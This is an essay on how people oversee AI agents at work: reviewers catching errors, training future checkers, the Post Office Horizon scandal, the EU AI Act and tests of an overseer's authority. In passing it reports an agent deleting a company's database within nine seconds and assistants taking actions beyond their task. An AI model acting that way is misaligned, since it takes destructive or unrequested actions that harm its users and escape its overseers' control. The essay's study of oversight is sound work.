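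In medicine, too, reviewers can remove a large share of errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Such review is needed, because *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found at least one verified failure in 31 percent of 565 notes from three commercial AI products. The audit did not measure how many of these failures clinicians would catch before signing the notes, though their sign-off is usually cited as the safeguard.

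Automation bias may also be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, while all four that found no bias used experts on work that suited them. Dhanorkar and colleagues also point out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. An experienced accounts clerk might therefore catch many more broken rules than the workers in the emissions experiment did.

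### Where later checkers will learn the work

Cabot Bank could turn its machine operators into error-finders within a few weeks because they already knew the job. Recent experiments also suggest that knowing the work helps. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated themselves as beginners in the programming language resolved 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced, though this is only a single error.

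Employers may be hiring fewer of the beginners who would become experienced checkers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not, mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more.

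Economists disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have hired fewer beginners even without AI. Comparing jobs within the same firm partly accounts for this, but a firm that is short of money may cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers but tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people. These results are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

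Employers will have a few years of low recruitment if interest rates were the main cause, but the gap will probably grow if AI was. Either way, the shortage would take time to appear, since a clerk who started at 22 in 2022 will be only 36 in 2036. Each company also has some reason to let others do the training, because a trained clerk can leave for a competitor.

Companies could still train people on purpose. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. An accounts office could have beginners enter some invoices by hand, or practice on old ones with known errors. Feedback may help a good deal. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results, though some of the gain may have come from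 practice alone. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

### Ways to organize the checking

The simplest design is to have someone check finished work. To save time, a company may ask people to check only the work its software flags, but they will then miss the errors it didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for food assistance in the United States. Even when the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, checking only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Checking some unflagged cases as well brought 27 to the target. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions.

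A person can also redo a sample of the work without seeing the agent's version, as keypunch verifiers did. This avoids anchoring and keeps the person in practice. A clerk who can enter 100 invoices a day could redo 20 in about a fifth of a day. But people disagree with each other as well as with the agent. The research assistants who prepared the answers for the Los Angeles study followed written guidelines, but on one of the legal requirements two of them disagreed about 12 percent of the files. The researchers had to assign three people to each file and use the majority view.

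Two people who separately check the same work can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second person found 18 of the first person's 30, or 60 percent. If the second person also found 60 percent of all the errors in the work, their 24 imply a total of 40. The two lists together contain 36 different errors, so about four remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other.

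Planting known errors in an agent's work directly measures what share of them the checkers catch. If they find 80 of 100, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent. The planted errors should include missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Even a varied set can overstate the checkers' catch rate, since planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, as *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns.

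That paper also suggests a reason to tell checkers how often the agent is wrong. When AI reviewers were told that 3 percent of drafts had errors, though 30 percent did, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Reviewers given the true figure always looked something up. People may behave differently, but a checker who believes the agent is almost never wrong has little reason to look anything up.

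Bainbridge warned against making an automatic system fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company could reduce that risk by telling its checkers that it plants some of the errors itself. It would have to remove any planted errors they missed before making payments.

Rotating reviewers should limit boredom, but it can leave them unfamiliar with what they are checking. In the plants Bainbridge describes, manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A checker who moves to a new group of suppliers every week may stay fresh but never learn that one of them always bills twice in December. Having the same person alternate between entering invoices and checking them would preserve that knowledge.

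Another approach is to spend less effort on watching the agent and more on setting rules beforehand and inspecting the results afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) recommends this partly because monitoring is the hardest part of supervision to keep up. But setting rules beforehand can go wrong. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of the seven, while those who set rules first blocked only about 40 percent. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, which left most of the decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive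 actions they were asked about. Not every approval was a mistake, since the excessive actions included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome.

Researchers have mostly tested people checking finished work, usually in sessions of a few hours at most. They plant errors to measure how well participants find them, not to learn whether planting errors every week keeps employees alert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and unaided practice but did not test them.

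A convincing trial would take place in real accounts offices and last at least a year. Researchers would assign the designs to teams at random, leave the agents' error rate at its normal low level, and have auditors compare a sample of payments with orders and delivery records. Some teams would use only software checks, at the same total cost. Human checking would prove worthwhile if the teams with human checkers let fewer errors through without holding up many more correct payments, and if they caught about as many errors in the twelfth month as in the first. The trial would also need checkers who had never processed invoices, because former clerks could do well for years without showing whether successors who lacked their experience would.

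## Do overseers have the authority and information to act?

A checker who finds an error may be unable to do anything about it. In Britain's post offices, the people who ran the branches noticed almost immediately that a new accounting system sometimes produced wrong figures. They reported the problem for years, but the Post Office made them pay for losses that existed only in the system's figures.

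### How the Post Office computerized its branches

Many British post offices are small branches inside shops, run by postmasters under contract to the Post Office. According to a public inquiry led by a retired judge (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), the Post Office began installing a system called Horizon in about September 1999 and had it in every branch by early 2002. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied the system through a British firm it later absorbed.

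The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) explains how the Post Office's Horizon accounting system worked. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The postmaster declared the cash on hand every day. At the end of each trading period (at first a week, later four or five weeks), the postmaster had to complete a statement before the branch could start the next period. If there was less cash than Horizon had calculated, the postmaster had to make up the difference immediately or out of future income. Horizon had no function for disputing a figure. A postmaster could only phone a helpline, and the Post Office still treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt.

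Comparing the cash in the drawer with Horizon's figure was quite a good way to find errors, because the cash was independent of the computer, like the deposit slips at Cabot Bank. But a mismatch could mean either that money was missing or that Horizon was wrong. Cabot's image balancers could look at the checks to find out which, while postmasters could not see the equivalent record, Fujitsu's log of every keystroke in every branch. The Post Office had a right to request the log, but the contract limited the number of requests each year. It generally relied instead on its own management reports, which the judge in the main civil case found confusing and sometimes wrong.

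In a second main ruling, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the same High Court judge found that Fujitsu could add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the postmaster's knowledge. Any transaction it added would look like the postmaster's own. The judge also identified 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and found evidence that 22 of them had lasting effects on those accounts.

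### Who paid for the errors

In England and Wales the Post Office prosecuted its own postmasters and staff. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data, and that another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted. Thousands more paid for losses that did not exist, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. The families of 13 people who died by suicide attribute the deaths to Horizon, and the inquiry's chair considered this a real possibility. The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed 39 of the 42 convictions in the *Hamilton* case, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

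Josephine Hamilton, for whom the case is named, called the Horizon helpdesk 26 times between October 2003 and June 2006. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had reported no evidence of theft. It dropped the charge after she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay more than £36,000. It refused to accept a plea that blamed the computer.

Her false accounting was declaring cash that the branch did not have. Other postmasters did the same because they could not afford to pay the shortfall and feared losing their branches. By demanding payment, the Post Office therefore damaged the only independent check on Horizon, since postmasters who declared the amount on the screen were no longer reporting what was in the drawer.

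### Why nobody acted on the reports

In 2001 Royal Mail engineers visited a branch that had complained of "phantom" transactions and saw them happen. Fujitsu still concluded that the operators had made mistakes. In 2010 staff from both companies discussed a bug that was affecting about 40 branches. According to a note for the meeting, branches might blame Horizon for future discrepancies if the bug became widely known. When another postmaster reported a phantom check in 2013, a senior Post Office official replied that "we have enough on with people asking us to look at things."

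The Post Office considered an independent review in August 2010. But Rod Ismay, its head of branch accounting, warned that any sign of doubt about Horizon would halt all criminal prosecutions and raise questions about past ones. The Post Office did not appoint outside reviewers until 2012. That January, its board asked whether press criticism of Horizon had merit, and part of the answer was that the Post Office had won every prosecution that relied on the system. This reasoning was circular, because defendants had lost or pleaded guilty without seeing the records they needed to challenge Horizon.

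The Court of Appeal did not decide whether individual employees trusted the system or suppressed their doubts. The inquiry's chair found that some, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the system could make errors, and left the detailed evidence for a later volume.

Postmasters and their assistants sometimes made mistakes, and three of the 42 appeals failed, so the Post Office could not write off every disputed loss. That was a good reason to consult the keystroke log, which could have shown what had happened in a particular branch.

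### What was particular to the Post Office

Horizon was an ordinary program, not an AI agent, and nobody had appointed the postmasters to supervise it. They checked the figures and answered for the result, which are two of the five parts of supervision, but they could not correct or stop the system.

The consequences for postmasters were unusually severe, partly because the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Postmasters' contracts made them liable for some losses, and the High Court's *Judgment (No.3) “Common Issues”* (2019) found that the Post Office had told them they owed more than the contracts required. An accounts clerk who approves a wrong payment may lose a bonus or a job, but will rarely have to repay the money or go to prison.

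Other companies are more likely to share the Post Office's conflict of interest. The Post Office investigated complaints about a system it had bought, and had strong reasons not to find anything wrong. A finance director who has promised the board large savings from AI agents has a milder conflict when a clerk reports that the agents are paying the wrong suppliers.

The term "moral crumple zone", which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in a 2019 article, fits what happened to the postmasters. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the technical system, and this protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators. They had taken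 a light on the control panel to mean that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The postmasters had even less control than the plant's operators, who could at least have closed another valve. But the nearest person is sometimes at fault. A clerk who had the invoice, the delivery note, ten minutes to check them and the power to refuse payment had control, and is at fault for approving the payment without opening either document. To tell that clerk from a postmaster, an investigator has to know what each could see and do at the time.

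### Calling an agent an employee

People who do have control may also feel less responsible than they are. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), tested whether this happens when companies describe AI agents as employees. The researchers, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23 percent said their organization already listed AI agents on its organization chart or a similar chart of who does what. The paper's invented example is an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews but needs a manager's approval to release a payment.

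In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to check up to five budgets or job descriptions that contained planted errors. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were identical across the three groups. On average, the description made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results among the 813 managers in the final analysis.

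The description of who wrote the documents did matter among managers whose organizations already had agents on their org charts. Those who thought ALEX-3 had written the documents scored 16 percent lower on accuracy than those who thought they had used a tool. The accuracy score combines the share of errors managers caught with the share of their objections that were correct. Those who thought ALEX-3 was the author also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Describing the author as a human employee did not have the same effect on accuracy.

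This subgroup was small. If it also made up 23 percent of the final sample, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each description. The researchers found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by company size, industry or use of AI, which makes the result more credible. But companies that put agents on their charts may differ from others in ways nobody measured. Some published summaries overstate the evidence. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18 percent fewer errors found without mentioning that the effect was limited to a subgroup.

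The managers who caught fewer errors were also more likely to ask for another review. Emma Wiles, who led the study, interprets this as passing the job on: "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she says in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026). That may be right, but the experiment paid managers to ask for another review when they had caught fewer than half the errors, so those who knew they had checked badly were right to ask.

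Wiles and colleagues use a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to approve something, and real authority, effective control that depends on information and initiative. The manager of an AI agent named Heath Ledger keeps formal authority over payments, but if the manager stops opening the invoices, the agent in effect decides which ones the company pays. According to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, one manager told the researchers that when an agent named Kevin goes wrong, people at work ask why Kevin made a mistake. But nobody can discipline Kevin, and a human will have to explain a mistaken payment to the auditor.

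Matthew Kropp, a co-author from BCG, told Fortune (2026) that the study is not a case against putting AI on organization charts, as long as companies define the agents' roles clearly. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for its mistakes. This would reduce the confusion about Kevin, but the Post Office was also clear about who was responsible for a branch's losses, and that did not make the arrangement fair. Holding an owner responsible is fair only if the owner can read the agent's log and stop the agent.

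### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with authority directly, though only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organizations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents certain serious risks, such as those to health, safety or fundamental rights.

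These duties have not started yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The office uses on the list include:

- choosing whom to hire, promote or dismiss
- assigning tasks on the basis of people's behavior or personal traits, and monitoring their performance
- judging whether individuals are creditworthy
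- assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance
- deciding who can receive public benefits

There are exceptions, including some narrow procedural tasks. Paying invoices is not on the list, so these rules would not cover most of the agents in an accounts-payable department. They would probably cover an AI system that ranked the department's clerks by how quickly they approved the agents' payments. They might not cover an AI version of Horizon if the Post Office used it only for accounting.

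*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the duties suit agents badly even where they apply. Suppliers have to specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to put them into practice. Agents can act faster than people can follow, especially when several work together. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has predicted what should trigger it, and a rollback cannot undo every action. Suppliers may also know too little about the underlying AI model to explain an agent's behavior. Close oversight costs money and can defeat the purpose of using an agent that works on its own.

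Speed seems to be the most serious of these problems. A person with a stop button can react to something nobody predicted, but not within nine seconds, which is how long an agent took to delete PocketOS's database. How much this matters depends on the work. If an invoice is due in 30 days, a company loses almost nothing by holding the payment overnight, and a clerk can then cancel in the morning what would otherwise have been irreversible. An agent that answers customers' questions in real time can't wait, so the company would have to limit what the agent can promise.

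### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. In his view, the requirement then makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the supplier blame the overseer when the system fails.

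Similarly, every Horizon trading statement carried a postmaster's declaration, so the accounts seemed to have human approval even when the postmaster had disputed the figure on the phone. But Green's main evidence is that people fail to notice errors or to judge when an algorithm is wrong. Postmasters did notice errors, and a legal duty to give them access to the log and a way to suspend a disputed debt could have helped them a great deal. Green's criticism is therefore stronger against a rule that only requires a person in the process than against one that gives that person power.

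Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and meet accuracy standards as well as provide for human oversight, so an overseer's approval does not excuse a bad system. And people sometimes catch errors, as the law students who reviewed debt cases in Los Angeles did. Green would reply that the students' employer should have to show that reviewers catch errors before it adopts the system. He proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in advance, show that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. A private company does not answer to voters, but it could submit the evidence to its auditors or, in countries such as Germany, its works council.

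### How to measure an overseer's authority

A job description that gives someone "authority" over an agent is weak evidence, but a company or a regulator can test the claim.

Access to the records is the easiest part to test. An auditor could choose 20 of an agent's payments at random and ask the overseer to show which documents the agent used for each one and who changed its instructions beforehand. The auditor should record how many payments the overseer can trace without anyone's permission, and how long it takes. Postmasters would have been unable to trace any of their transactions this way. The auditor should also check whether the supplier or the IT department can alter the log without leaving a trace, because access to the log is much less useful if they can.

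The power to halt an agent needs to be tested in a drill, in which the overseer stops the agent on an ordinary working day and the auditor measures how long it takes to stop and how many payments go out in the meantime. It also matters who can restart the agent. If a sales manager can switch it back on ten minutes later without answering the overseer's objection, the overseer can only delay it. The number of real halts in a year is harder to interpret, since a very reliable agent may never need to be stopped. But if inspectors keep finding wrong payments in samples and nobody has ever stopped the agent, something is probably discouraging people from doing so.

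A company can check whether overseers have enough time by comparing the minutes they have for each case, after their other duties, with the minutes careful checkers need on cases with planted errors. Someone with 200 approvals a day and two free hours has 36 seconds for each, whatever the official allowance is.

Whether the company punishes overseers for halting an agent is the hardest thing to measure, and possibly the most important. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, 98 percent of one comparison group asked for another review when it was free, but only 45 percent did when an unnecessary request cost them money. Some of the requests they gave up were presumably unnecessary, but a penalty for unnecessary requests can also discourage useful ones.

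A company could compare the pay, performance ratings and contract renewals of people who halted agents with those of similar colleagues who did not. There will often be too few cases for statistics, so it should also look at individual cases. False alarms are the more revealing ones, because a clerk who stops a fraud will usually be thanked. If a clerk stopped a legitimate payment for a good reason, made the company pay a supplier late and got a bad review, colleagues will learn to wait until they are certain, and by then the agent may have paid.

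Regulators could also ask how often the company sides with the overseer in disputes about the agent's work, and who investigates those disputes. The Post Office always accepted Horizon's figure. The right rate will vary, because some overseers are wrong more often than others, but if it is close to zero over hundreds of disputes, the regulator should have an outsider check a sample of them against the original log.
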